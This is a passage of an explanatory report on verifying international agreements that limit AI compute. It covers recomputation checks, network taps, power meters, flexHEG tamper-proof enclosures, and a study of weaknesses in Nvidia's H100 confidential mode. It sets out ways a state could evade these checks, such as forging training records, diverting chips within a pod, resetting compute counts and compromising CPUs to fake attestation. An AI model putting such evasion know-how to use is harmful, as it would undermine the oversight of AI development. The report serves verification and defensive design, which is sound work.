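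Training is harder to check. A would save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals, and B would rerun the stretch between two neighbouring ones. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to cheat. A could join the records of two different training runs, so that only one stretch is false and a random sample would probably miss it. A could also write "training" code that copies in weights calculated earlier. To make such forgeries harder, B could test every stretch for sudden jumps in the weights, which takes little compute, and require A to start from random values and read its data in an order that A did not choose. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order also cannot be fixed in advance when a model generates its own training data, as in some reinforcement learning. Exact repetition at least seems possible, since Google DeepMind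 has reported training its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure.

### Power meters and trusted clusters

Baker and colleagues divide outside monitoring into two layers, network taps and analog sensors, either of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The taps would record samples of the data passing between servers, or even between individual chips, including the small programs that GPUs run. B would then check whether the data fit the work A declared. Nobody has worked out how to do this reliably. The volume of data is also a problem, since a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

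Analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use or temperature, would help B find out whether A's chips did more work than A declared. Recomputation would test whether the declared work was real. A power meter does not measure computation directly, because chips often wait for data. Their utilisation, the share of their theoretical maximum that they achieve, may be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

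In the simplest method, B uses the meters only to count the hours in which chips were active, and compares these with the hours the declared work should have taken:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × best achievable utilisation).

Suppose all of A's 10,000 chips run only declared work for a day, at 40 per cent utilisation, for a total of 240,000 chip-hours. If B also estimates that 40 per cent is the best achievable utilisation, the declared work accounts for every hour. If B estimates 42 per cent, about 11,400 chip-hours seem to be missing. Diverting 100 chips for the day would take only 2,400, so a small error in B's estimate could produce a false alarm nearly five times the size of the diversion B is trying to detect. A lower estimate would avoid the false alarm but leave room for A to cheat.

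B could also estimate the number of operations from the energy used, or compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain. They think outside monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. Agreements can probably do so in their early years, before better algorithms let a cheat do more with less computation. Small error margins might also require a sensor or tap for each chip, so millions of devices might be needed. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

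The data from taps and sensors would go to trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both states help secure. B provides the computers, guards them and runs the analysis. A controls the space around them, supervises B's operators and limits what information leaves, which can include blocking radio signals and checking that nobody walks out with a storage device. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard than an auditing environment in every data centre, but A's secret data would have to travel to them. Cankaya therefore prefers to keep the data at A's site, and accepts that each extra site is another place where secrets could leak to B.

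### Encrypted traffic and the links between chips

Outside monitoring can conflict with the chip features described earlier. In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange, so a tap between them would record only encrypted data. Baker and colleagues conclude that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or A shares the key. A could release keys only to computers it supervises. The alternative is to use confidential computing only for occasional tests on a few machines, but B would then lose most of the attested evidence.

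*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a design in which traffic can stay encrypted because B's device does not have to read it. The device records hashes of the traffic, and A must later show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output leaves for smuggled results. Random numbers in the traffic are another difficulty because B cannot recompute them. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* proposes that the device at the boundary erase single-use numbers in metadata and any signals hidden in timing.

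Taps would reveal the most on the links between AI chips and between a chip and its memory, but these links are also the hardest to tap. They carry terabytes a second, some use Nvidia's proprietary technology, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. Tapping them would mean redesigning these parts, and some researchers would go further and build a guarantee processor next to each chip. Links between servers are slower and more standardised, but they carry only part of the traffic.

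Cankaya avoids the redesign by placing taps at the edge of each pod, where users' requests and the model's answers travel alongside much unrelated traffic, such as file transfers and remote logins. This suits a site like A's, which claims to do only inference. A large declared training run would require a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster links. Even at an inference site, the 100 diverted chips would fit inside one pod of a few hundred, so they could train together without their exchanges crossing a tap. B would then have to notice the training data going in or the finished model coming out.

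A memory challenge might help close this gap. B's device would fill the pod's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it under a time limit. A could not answer correctly while keeping a half-trained model in the same memory. Fetching the missing data from another server would take about one to two microseconds, compared with around a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a device on the network can use timing to tell one server's memory from another's.

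### What remains to be built

Cankaya describes the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Commercial taps exist, and the recomputation results come from real GPUs, but nobody has assembled the complete system or let a skilled team attack it. The tests on honest operators are weak evidence of how it would perform against a state that had rehearsed on a replica.

Some of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. The taps need a component that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, but a treaty would probably require a purpose-made circuit that nobody has produced. The engineering company Amodo Design is still investigating whether simple fibre splitters work at the speeds of modern data-centre links. If they don't, tapping the faster links needed to monitor training could take longer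 and cost more.

Other unresolved questions could change the design itself. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic in and out of a data centre is at most about a hundred times the traffic from users' requests, but the actual mix of traffic is unknown. It is also unclear how B's devices could raise an alarm that A could not block, or how the two states would install and power the devices securely. The target of weeks or months therefore covers installing a finished system, and finishing it would take additional time.

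## The case for new, purpose-built secure hardware

Network taps at the edge of a pod of chips would miss a training run that stayed inside the pod. One way to close this gap is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that the inspected country cannot open without leaving traces or destroying the chip. This would require new hardware, which its supporters think a high-stakes agreement would need.

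Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give several reasons to expect commercial security features to fall short. Chip makers plan for opponents weaker than a state, and they hurry new chips to market ahead of their competitors, which leaves less time to test security. Most buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are. A government that wanted other manufacturers to copy a good design might also find that it could not separate the security features from the rest of the maker's proprietary system.

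Security features that share a chip with functions built for speed can also be hard to repair. Makers can fix some flaws by updating the chip's firmware, but a flaw in the silicon remains until the next generation of chips. The *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, therefore gave special attention to finding silicon flaws in leading AI chips such as the H100.

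Software is unlikely to make up for weak hardware security soon. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, accepts that zero-knowledge proofs could in theory verify some claims without new hardware, but thinks they require far too much computation to be practical for AI. zkLLM, a system that generates such proofs for language models, is slow, which supports this view.

### How a flexHEG works

The researcher David Dalrymple, also known as davidad, devised a type of secure hardware called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops his idea. It is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a separate secure processor that monitors an AI chip's data traffic and can check or enforce agreed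 rules. The secure enclosure is a sealed case that protects the AI chip and the guarantee processor from physical interference.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to connect the two processors. For stronger guarantees, it proposes an interlock, a component that forms the only route into the AI chip. When A starts a job, the code and data pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The results leave the AI chip by the same route. If they are going to another chip, the interlock encrypts them first so that nobody can read or change them on the way.

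The guarantee processors also control which chips can work together. Each one creates an encryption key for the data it sends and shares that key only with approved recipients. A chip outside the approved group cannot read the data, so A cannot secretly add that chip to a training run. B could require A's guarantee processors to report each proposed group to an outside authority before work begins. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own.

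With an interlock, B would not need to understand or trust much of the AI chip's internal design. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, and a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of them could check that unit's work. The guarantee processor could be simple, like an outside monitoring device, and its designers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip maker's secrets.

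### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

A mesh of fine conductors could run through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit could constantly measure the mesh's electrical properties, which would change if A drilled through a wall. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and the brief voltage disturbances that attackers use to make a processor skip a security check. A battery would keep the sensors working if A cut the power.

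The response to tampering depends on what the agreement requires of the device. If B only wants trustworthy reports, the device can erase its secret keys, including the one that signs the reports. A could still use the AI chip, but could no longer produce evidence that B would accept. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough for this purpose.

If the device has to enforce a rule even after A stops cooperating, it must disable the AI chip before A can free it. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to do this:

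- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the chip itself, so it suits chips already in use.
- The maker could build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage. The chip would work only with a certain pattern of them, and tampering would close many more.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns at intense heat, could destroy important parts of the chip. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

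An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200. Air could flow through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and radio measurements could show whether the foam has kept its shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Repairs are harder to accommodate. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. The company attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Opening an enclosure for each repair would regularly give A the chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that the system can survive a few failures. This is easier in a large enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, but an attacker who breaches it gains control of more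 chips.

### Enforcing a limit on training computation

Suppose the two states agree that A may not use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and A's guarantee processors enforce the limit. Each processor could easily count the operations on its own chip, but in a training run the chips constantly exchange partial results. The processors have to combine their counts without counting the same work twice.

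Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs another 1,000 and sends the data back. If the data carried only a single total, chip 1 would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a list, with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. The list travels with any data that the chip sends. When a processor receives another list, it compares the two counts for each chip and keeps the larger:

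new count for chip i = max(own count for chip i, received count for chip i).

The total is the sum of the counts on the list. In the example, chip 1 receives a list with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip 2. It already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only the entry for chip 2 and gets a total of 3,000.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list covering all of A's 10,000 chips would be about 280 kilobytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data the chips exchange. If A diverted 100 chips to a secret training run, their entries would add up to 10^24 after about 116 days, and the guarantee processors would block any further work on the model.

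A could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new training data. To prevent this, the interlock would hash all incoming data. A would have to show that an auditor had examined data with that hash, or wait until the data reached a certain age. Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay of about three months. A could still reach 10^25 operations by joining ten runs of 10^24, but the nine delays between them would add about 27 months.

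Another way round the limit is to train several smaller models separately and combine them as specialised parts of one system. The guarantee processors would not detect any connection between the training runs. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the limit lower to account for this workaround.

The method also has two basic difficulties. First, it assumes that each guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations accurately. Petrie and Aarne propose using the chip's performance counters, the programs it runs or its power use, but the first two require some trust in the AI chip, and power use gives only an approximate figure. Second, the list includes all work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it was training. A pod of 300 chips answering users' questions would reach 10^24 operations in about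 39 days, even without counting the operations used to train its model. Unless the guarantee processors could tell training from inference, A would have to restart the pod before then to clear its memory and begin a new count.

For rules that depend on the type of work, Petrie and Aarne propose a compute graph, a record of every operation and the data it used. A's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would check a sample. They estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of records a second, which comes to 100 megabytes a second for A's site. The processors would have to divide up the analysis, and doing this reliably still requires significant research. Even then, the processors could not check compliance with some rules. For example, a chip that searches software for security flaws cannot determine whether its owner will repair or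 exploit them.

### Who can change the rules

AI methods change quickly, so a fixed set of rules would soon be out of date. But the rules would not constrain A if A could rewrite them alone, and A would be unlikely to accept a device whose rules B could rewrite alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept a firmware update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The processor would hash the new firmware, check each signature against that hash and a stored list of public keys, and count the valid signatures, ignoring duplicates. With k = 4 and n = 5, any four parties could change the rules and any two could block a change. Small adjustments, such as moving a limit within an agreed range, might need fewer signatures than a new set of rules.

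A could decline to install an update it disliked. In a system that only verifies, this would not matter much, because each report would show B which version of the rules the device had used. An enforcement system could require the chip to receive a signed licence perhaps every three months, and each licence could state the oldest version of the rules it allowed. If A failed to update, the chip would stop when its current licence ran out. According to Petrie and colleagues, licences are also the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, since A could block any direct command to stop.

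### Around existing chips or inside new ones

A flexHEG could be added to chips already in use or built into new ones. In a retrofit, the guarantee processor could go into a spare slot in the server or replace an existing part. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outside developers to replace. It already encrypts data leaving the server and has programmable processors. An enclosure would then go around the server or the whole rack. Like the retrofits for outside monitoring, a flexHEG retrofit might also cover Huawei's chips.

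However, much of the traffic between GPUs never passes through a network card. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, the chips exchange data over internal links that bypass it. A guarantee processor on the network card would have to read the GPUs' memory to monitor work inside the rack, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what it reads. At the time they wrote, Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory.

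If the maker builds the guarantee processor into the AI chip, A would have to alter signals inside the silicon to deceive it, which is much harder than altering them on a circuit board. Nobody could divert chips from the factory before the guarantee processor was added. But a built-in processor needs the maker's cooperation and years of preparation, and cannot help with chips already sold. It may also be harder for outsiders to examine, unless the maker keeps it in a separate block and publishes that part of the design.

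Baker and colleagues want leading chipmakers to adopt open, vetted designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and to add tamper protection to the chip itself. These changes would strengthen features that AI chips already have, whereas a flexHEG adds a processor to monitor the AI chip. The first plan depends on the chipmakers, and so does the flexHEG unless it is retrofitted. Chipmakers could start from open security designs such as OpenTitan, but they would need a reason to use them. Petrie and colleagues hope that export controls and companies' fear of model theft will create demand, and the market has moved somewhat in this direction. VentureBeat presents the encryption in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks partly as a defence against hostile states. However, that encryption protects a customer's data and does not provide the independent processor or sealed enclosure of a flexHEG.

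### Prototypes and funding

Developers have built some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. Longview Philanthropy refers to another prototype that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to messages, although it still relies on the server's CPU being trustworthy. At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presenters reported tests of a method for making a GPU destroy itself using commercially available products. They described their method as ready for immediate use, but the harder part is making an enclosure that detects a skilled attack in time and doesn't destroy expensive chips by mistake.

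Funding has come mainly from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended grants of about $4.1 million. The largest were $1.34 million for two projects at the company Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design, the company investigating fibre splitters for network taps. It also recommended $461,000 for the company TamperSec and about $1 million for university groups. The fund warned that some of these grants might not go ahead. Longview Philanthropy followed with a funding call, open until June 2025, and expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, enclosures that fit existing chips, and teams to attack them.

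Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working flexHEG for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million. That would pay for a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor on the network card and automated checks. Even if both funders spent everything they planned, the total would be near the bottom of that range, and some of Longview's money was for other kinds of device. None of the prototypes described above is a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne hoped one would be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

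### Could a state break it?

No flexHEG has withstood an attack by a state, and flexHEG's designers do not claim that one would. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four commercial devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security hardware. No one had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

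Their answer, like Cankaya's, is deterrence. To train a large model in secret, A would have to open many enclosures, and one visible mistake could expose the whole operation. Deterrence works better for higher compute limits. A group of 100 chips would need more than 30 years to reach 10^26 operations, so A would have to tamper with thousands. But A could reach 10^24 in four months by opening 100 enclosures, which a determined state might manage.

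The answer also assumes that A wants to hide what it is doing. Longview Philanthropy doubts that any such mechanism can stop a state willing to break the rules openly. A flexHEG meant to enforce rules after the agreement has collapsed would have to withstand attacks by thousands of specialists who have no need for secrecy.

A shared design adds another risk, because a flaw in one guarantee processor would be in all of them. If A found a way past the processor's software, it could use the same method on every chip it owned. Each guarantee processor also holds the keys of the chips that send it data, so an attacker who extracted the keys from even one processor could impersonate those chips and send false operation counts to others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each processor occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key it never shares, which would expose the impostor.

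Open designs would give both states' experts a chance to find flaws first, and updates could fix the ones in software. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, Davidad is more optimistic, citing HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. This is encouraging for the guarantee processor's code, but mathematical proofs about software do not cover the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that physical defences are much harder to verify in this way. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor and an enclosure, so an attacker would have to find flaws in both designs.

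### The power to switch chips off

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be seriously abused. Whoever issues the licences could withhold them from a company or country for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A state that helped make the devices could also hide a weakness in them and use it to disable a rival's chips, or to introduce small errors that slowed the rival's research. Petrie and Aarne compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

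Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They would also require several major states to approve each rule, so that no state could use the system for its own political purposes without persuading others that the threat was real.

Requiring several parties to approve protects A well against new rules, but less well against the loss of its licences. If A and B both have to sign every licence, B can shut down A's data centre by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, A can license itself and ignore the agreement. Adding more states would help only if they were independent of both sides, and A may not believe they are.

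One remedy is a baseline ruleset, which lists permitted uses that nobody can revoke. When a licence expired, the chip would allow only these uses instead of stopping. For instance, State A's data centre could keep running models that both states had already approved, but could not train new ones. But if the baseline rules contained a loophole, nobody could force A to install a fix.

The states could also leave out enforcement and use flexHEGs only to produce evidence. Petrie and colleagues argue that such devices would give governments no power to coerce that they do not already have. A tamper-evident enclosure might be enough for this purpose, and it would be easier to build than one that destroys the chip. B would learn of a violation but would have to respond by other means. A could openly leave the agreement at any time with its chips still working.

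## How well current chips resist tampering by their owners

State B can rely on reports from State A's AI chips only if A cannot falsify them. A keeps the chips in its own building and can spend years trying to tamper with them. The public evidence on whether the chips would resist consists mainly of the makers' security claims, an outside study of Nvidia's H100, and successful attacks on commercial products.

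### What Nvidia designed its chips to withstand

Nertney and Mandakolathur list the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode should withstand on Hopper and Blackwell chips, including software attacks, attempts to restore old firmware or resend old messages, and "basic physical attacks". Against these basic physical attacks, Nvidia aims to prevent anyone from reading data or code from the connections between a server's parts. The list excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, which means stopping the machine from working.

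The software attacks on this list are fairly close to those a treaty would have to guard against. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent who controls the server's start-up firmware, its operating system and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. This opponent can also try to replace the GPU's firmware, or remove the GPU and put it back. State A could do all of these things, and Nvidia intends the confidential mode to protect code and data even then.

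The exclusions are a bigger problem. Gu and colleagues explain that opening a modern chip's packaging is difficult and will probably destroy the chip. That would deter a rogue employee at a cloud company, but State A owns 10,000 chips. It could ruin 50 of them in a laboratory, which would cost $1.5 million at $30,000 per chip, and use what it learned on the rest.

Denial of service also has different consequences under a treaty. A cloud customer whose machine stops working loses some time and can go to another company. Under a treaty, State A could stop its chips from reporting whenever it wanted to use them for a forbidden job, and attestation cannot prevent this. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. But chips also stop reporting because of ordinary hardware faults. If A's 10,000 chips were interrupted at the same rate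 as those in Meta's Llama 3 training run, there would be about five interruptions a day. B would need a rule for how long a chip could go without reporting before this counted as a violation.

The commercial design works against a verifier in one respect. Nvidia turns off the chip's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. The verifier might want that information, and Petrie and Aarne proposed these counters as one way to measure how much computation a chip had done.

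### An independent study of the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University investigated how Nvidia's confidential mode works and whether it meets its stated aims. Nvidia has published few technical details, so they reconstructed much of the design. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from its closed software and compared the results with its patents. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD CPUs, but they tested one GPU at a time because their setup did not support more in confidential mode.

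Several small processors inside the GPU carry out secure boot in sequence. The program that checks the GPU's certificates uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a fake root certificate.

Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the GPU the server's owner can still see. They read every location in the 16-megabyte area through which the host server normally reaches the GPU's registers, the small storage locations that control the GPU and report its state. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent of the roughly 4.2 million readings returned zero, and 1,042 locations, or 0.02 per cent, returned other values, compared with 7.94 per cent when the mode was off. Nvidia leaves some registers accessible so that the owner can manage the GPU, but has not published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues ask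 the company to explain why each of the 1,042 needs to be visible.

The largest part of the study followed data between the protected virtual machine on the CPU and the GPU. There are six routes, and all of them pass through memory that the server's owner can read. The system encrypted the contents of commands, memory transfers and error reports. It did less to protect the information around them:

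- The owner could read the records that keep track of queued commands, although not the commands themselves.
- The time taken by a large memory transfer could reveal something about its size.
- The signals confirming that the GPU had wiped its memory had no protection.

Gu and colleagues conclude that leaks like these could show an attacker what kind of computation is running and might, in some cases, let the attacker interfere with it. They recommend encrypting the remaining records and making timing less informative. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

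Most of these weaknesses matter less to State B than they would to a cloud customer. State A already knows what its own chips are computing, so it gains nothing from a leak of that information. Possible interference matters more, because B needs the chip's actual computation to match the record. The unprotected signals for wiping memory could also matter if that memory had held B's secret test questions. But none of the study's findings would let A forge an attestation report, which is what A would want most. The conference slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* call the confidential mode "a major step forward".

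Gu and colleagues could learn least about CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA is the route that matters most to a verifier because it carries the model weights, the training data and the programs. Its main components are closed, so the researchers could see CUDA obtain encryption keys but had to speculate about how it used them. They rated the security of this route as unknown. They also could not inspect the GPU's firmware.

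Two other things limit how far the results apply to A's data centre. The study did not test many GPUs working together, as large models require. The H100s also ran firmware older than the minimum version in Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, so later updates may have fixed some weaknesses or introduced others.

### Why the GPU is only as secure as the CPU

Even a flawless GPU could not give B reliable evidence by itself, because all the sensitive code and data sit in the protected virtual machine on the CPU before they go to the GPU. The virtual machine also holds the keys that protect traffic between the CPU and GPU (44 of them on an H100) and can change the GPU's settings. According to Gu and colleagues, anyone who compromises the virtual machine therefore also undermines the GPU's protection.

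The CPU makers' record gives B some reason to worry. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on security flaws in AMD's technology for protected virtual machines and four on Intel's, all from 2022 to 2026. Fixing these flaws requires prompt updates to the CPU's firmware or microcode, its lowest-level instructions. State A decides when to install updates in its own data centre. B could refuse reports from CPUs with old versions, but it would still be exposed to any flaw that A had found and the maker had not.

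The dependence on the CPU also reduces the number of successful attacks A needs. Each H100 has its own signing key, so stealing the key from one chip would not let A sign reports as another, and A would have to steal 100 keys to falsify the GPU reports of its 100 diverted chips. But a server can place eight GPUs under one protected virtual machine. If A could compromise that virtual machine, it would need to do so on only about 13 servers.

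### What each generation encrypts

Encryption makes it harder for a chip's owner to read or change data as they move around a server. Nvidia has added more encryption with each generation, but its documentation does not clearly cover every part of the server.

| Generation | GPU memory | Links between GPUs | Link to the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Not encrypted | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
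| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encryption unconfirmed | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encryption unconfirmed | Encrypted across the rack | Encrypted |

Nvidia does not encrypt the H100's memory because it sits in the same package as the processor, where common tools cannot easily reach it. The hardware stops other parts of the server from accessing the protected area of memory. Nvidia also describes GPU memory as protected on Blackwell and Rubin, but that may refer to the same kind of access control. Nvidia's release notes confirm encryption for the external memory of the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card. It is not safe to assume that the B200 or Rubin encrypts its memory unless Nvidia documents it.

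The links between Hopper GPUs are a more obvious gap, because Nvidia left them unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Blackwell has hardware for encrypting these links, but software support came later. The August 2025 release notes still listed support for only one B200 in each protected virtual machine. Nvidia's later post on confidential computing performance lists support for eight.

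On Hopper and Blackwell, data for the GPU pass through a shared area of the CPU's memory, so software must encrypt everything before placing it there. Gu and colleagues warn that developers may leave some of it unprotected by mistake. The TDISP standard would remove the need for this shared area. In February 2026, Linux added its first support for the link encryption that TDISP relies on, and more support is planned.

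Encrypting very large amounts of data with the same key also gradually weakens the protection. When Nvidia published the release notes, Hopper's eight-GPU mode could not replace its keys during a session, so users had to shut down the virtual machine and start another to get new ones. This would be inconvenient for a training run lasting months, and B would have to check each new virtual machine.

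Many Blackwell chips may be unable to use the confidential mode because of the CPU they are paired with. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks use its Grace CPU, for which Nvidia lists confidential computing as "NA". Nvidia says many of today's largest AI deployments are built on these racks. Their replacement, the Vera Rubin rack, uses the newer Vera CPU, which supports confidential computing. An agreement that relied on attestation would therefore have to specify complete servers and racks, not just the GPU model.

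### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers with physical access and cheap equipment defeated attestation from leading chipmakers. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* links this work to security products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The makers respond that these products are not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia's white paper had already excluded such attacks in August 2025.

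This is a reasonable answer to a cloud customer, but it doesn't help State B, because State A has all the physical access it needs. The low cost also matters, because if breaking a chip took a national laboratory several years, B could hope that A would find it too expensive to repeat. The 2025 results suggest that B should not accept reports from these products as proof on their own when A has had unsupervised physical access to them. B would have to guard against that access by other means, such as cameras and seals.

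### RAND's reasons for doubt

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and concluded that verification through chips or outside devices "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure progress substantially. They doubt existing chips partly because hardware security has a mixed record. The CPU flaws are an example, since they affect protected virtual machines that AMD and Intel designed specifically to withstand a hostile operator.

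Outsiders have done little to test AI chips, so a short list of known flaws would be only weak evidence that the chips are secure. Nvidia's confidential mode became generally available only in February 2024. Gu and colleagues had to consult patents and developer forum posts to work out which processor did what, and effort spent understanding the design leaves less for attacking it.

Baker and colleagues also worry that chipmakers put performance before security. Nvidia's history gives some support for this. Its engineers asked for the H100's confidential computing features late in the chip's hardware development and had to fit them into the existing design. Gu and colleagues trace several of the weaknesses they found to older software that Nvidia had to update piece by piece to keep customers' programs working. These choices made sense for a company selling fast chips, but a verifier would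 have preferred a simpler system with fewer routes to protect.

Each weakness is more serious when chips are used to verify an international agreement. An ordinary customer can expect the chips' operator to report a break-in, but here the country being verified would be the one breaking in. It could also keep a weakness it found secret for years and use it only when it had the most to gain.

Finally, some flaws cannot be patched. The H100's first start-up code is permanent, so A cannot alter it, but Nvidia cannot repair it either. If that code had a serious flaw, Nvidia could revoke the certificates of the affected chips. B would then know not to trust their reports, but the chips would still work, and A could keep training models on them. Baker and colleagues accept that states might have to replace insecure AI chips.

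### Why existing features might still be enough

These are reasons to expect flaws, but they do not show that A could exploit one at the scale it needs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features may prove secure enough. They think verification through the chip could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, because the chip has the most direct access to its own computations.

The security of some devices has improved. Researchers previously reconstructed AI models from the traffic between a CPU and a GPU, and Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make that harder. Blackwell and Rubin improve security further by adding more encryption. Outside AI, nobody has publicly broken the four commercial security devices that Petrie and Aarne identified as having the highest US rating. This shows that strong physical protection is possible, but not that AI chips have it, because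 those devices are much simpler than a GPU.

State A's need for secrecy also helps B. Breaking a chip in a laboratory is only the beginning, because A must then repeat the attack on working machines without leaving any sign. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a way that B would notice. If A has to attack all 100 diverted chips, the chance of at least one such mistake is

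1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

If it can attack the CPUs of 13 servers instead, the chance is about 12 per cent. Both figures assume the attempts are independent, and the 1 per cent is illustrative. But they show that attacking the CPUs could be much safer for A than attacking each GPU.

B cannot always count on such mistakes. If A obtains a genuine signing key, a false report signed with it looks the same as a true one. B would have to learn of the attack from something else, such as a damaged server, a second source of evidence or an employee who discloses it.

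### Tests that could settle the question

More studies like Gu and colleagues' would help, but they would not settle how well the chips resist tampering by a state. To settle that, testers would need roughly the resources State A would have, including plenty of chips to destroy, a well-equipped laboratory and at least a year. They would also need to test the CPU and GPU together, in the large multi-GPU systems that a treaty would cover.

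The test should also clearly define success. The attackers would have to make B's software accept a report that a chip was running approved work when it was running something else. They would then have to repeat this on about 100 chips without leaving a trace an inspector could find. Managing only the first part would show that the reports are not reliable by themselves. If the attackers managed both, the chips would be unsuitable for this agreement even with inspections.

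If the testers failed to break the system, the result would be harder to interpret, since another team might succeed. It would still be useful if they published their budget, time and methods of checking for traces. B could then compare what the team used, for example $20 million and 18 months, with what A might spend. Each new generation of chips, and perhaps each major firmware update, would need its own test.

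Nvidia could make such tests more informative by giving the testers access to its closed components. The testers would want the source code for CUDA and the GPU's firmware, an explanation of the 1,042 visible registers, and the permanent start-up code. Nvidia might resist publishing these, but could show them to selected experts under a confidentiality agreement.

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a contest run by the US standards agency NIST could carry out the attacks. Intelligence agencies have the most relevant skills, but they have a reason to keep quiet about any flaw they find. If A's agency announced that it had failed to break the chips, B would have no reason to believe it. B would need to test the same models itself, and even then it could not rule out that A had found a flaw B's experts had missed.

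## What cameras, seals and inspections can add

The cheap attacks of 2025 require someone to open a server and fit a device between its memory modules and their slots. If State B could be sure that nobody in State A's data centre was doing this, the flaws those attacks exploit would matter much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Cankaya calls physical monitoring necessary for the foreseeable future, and doubts that other methods alone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state.

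### How a tamper-evident camera works

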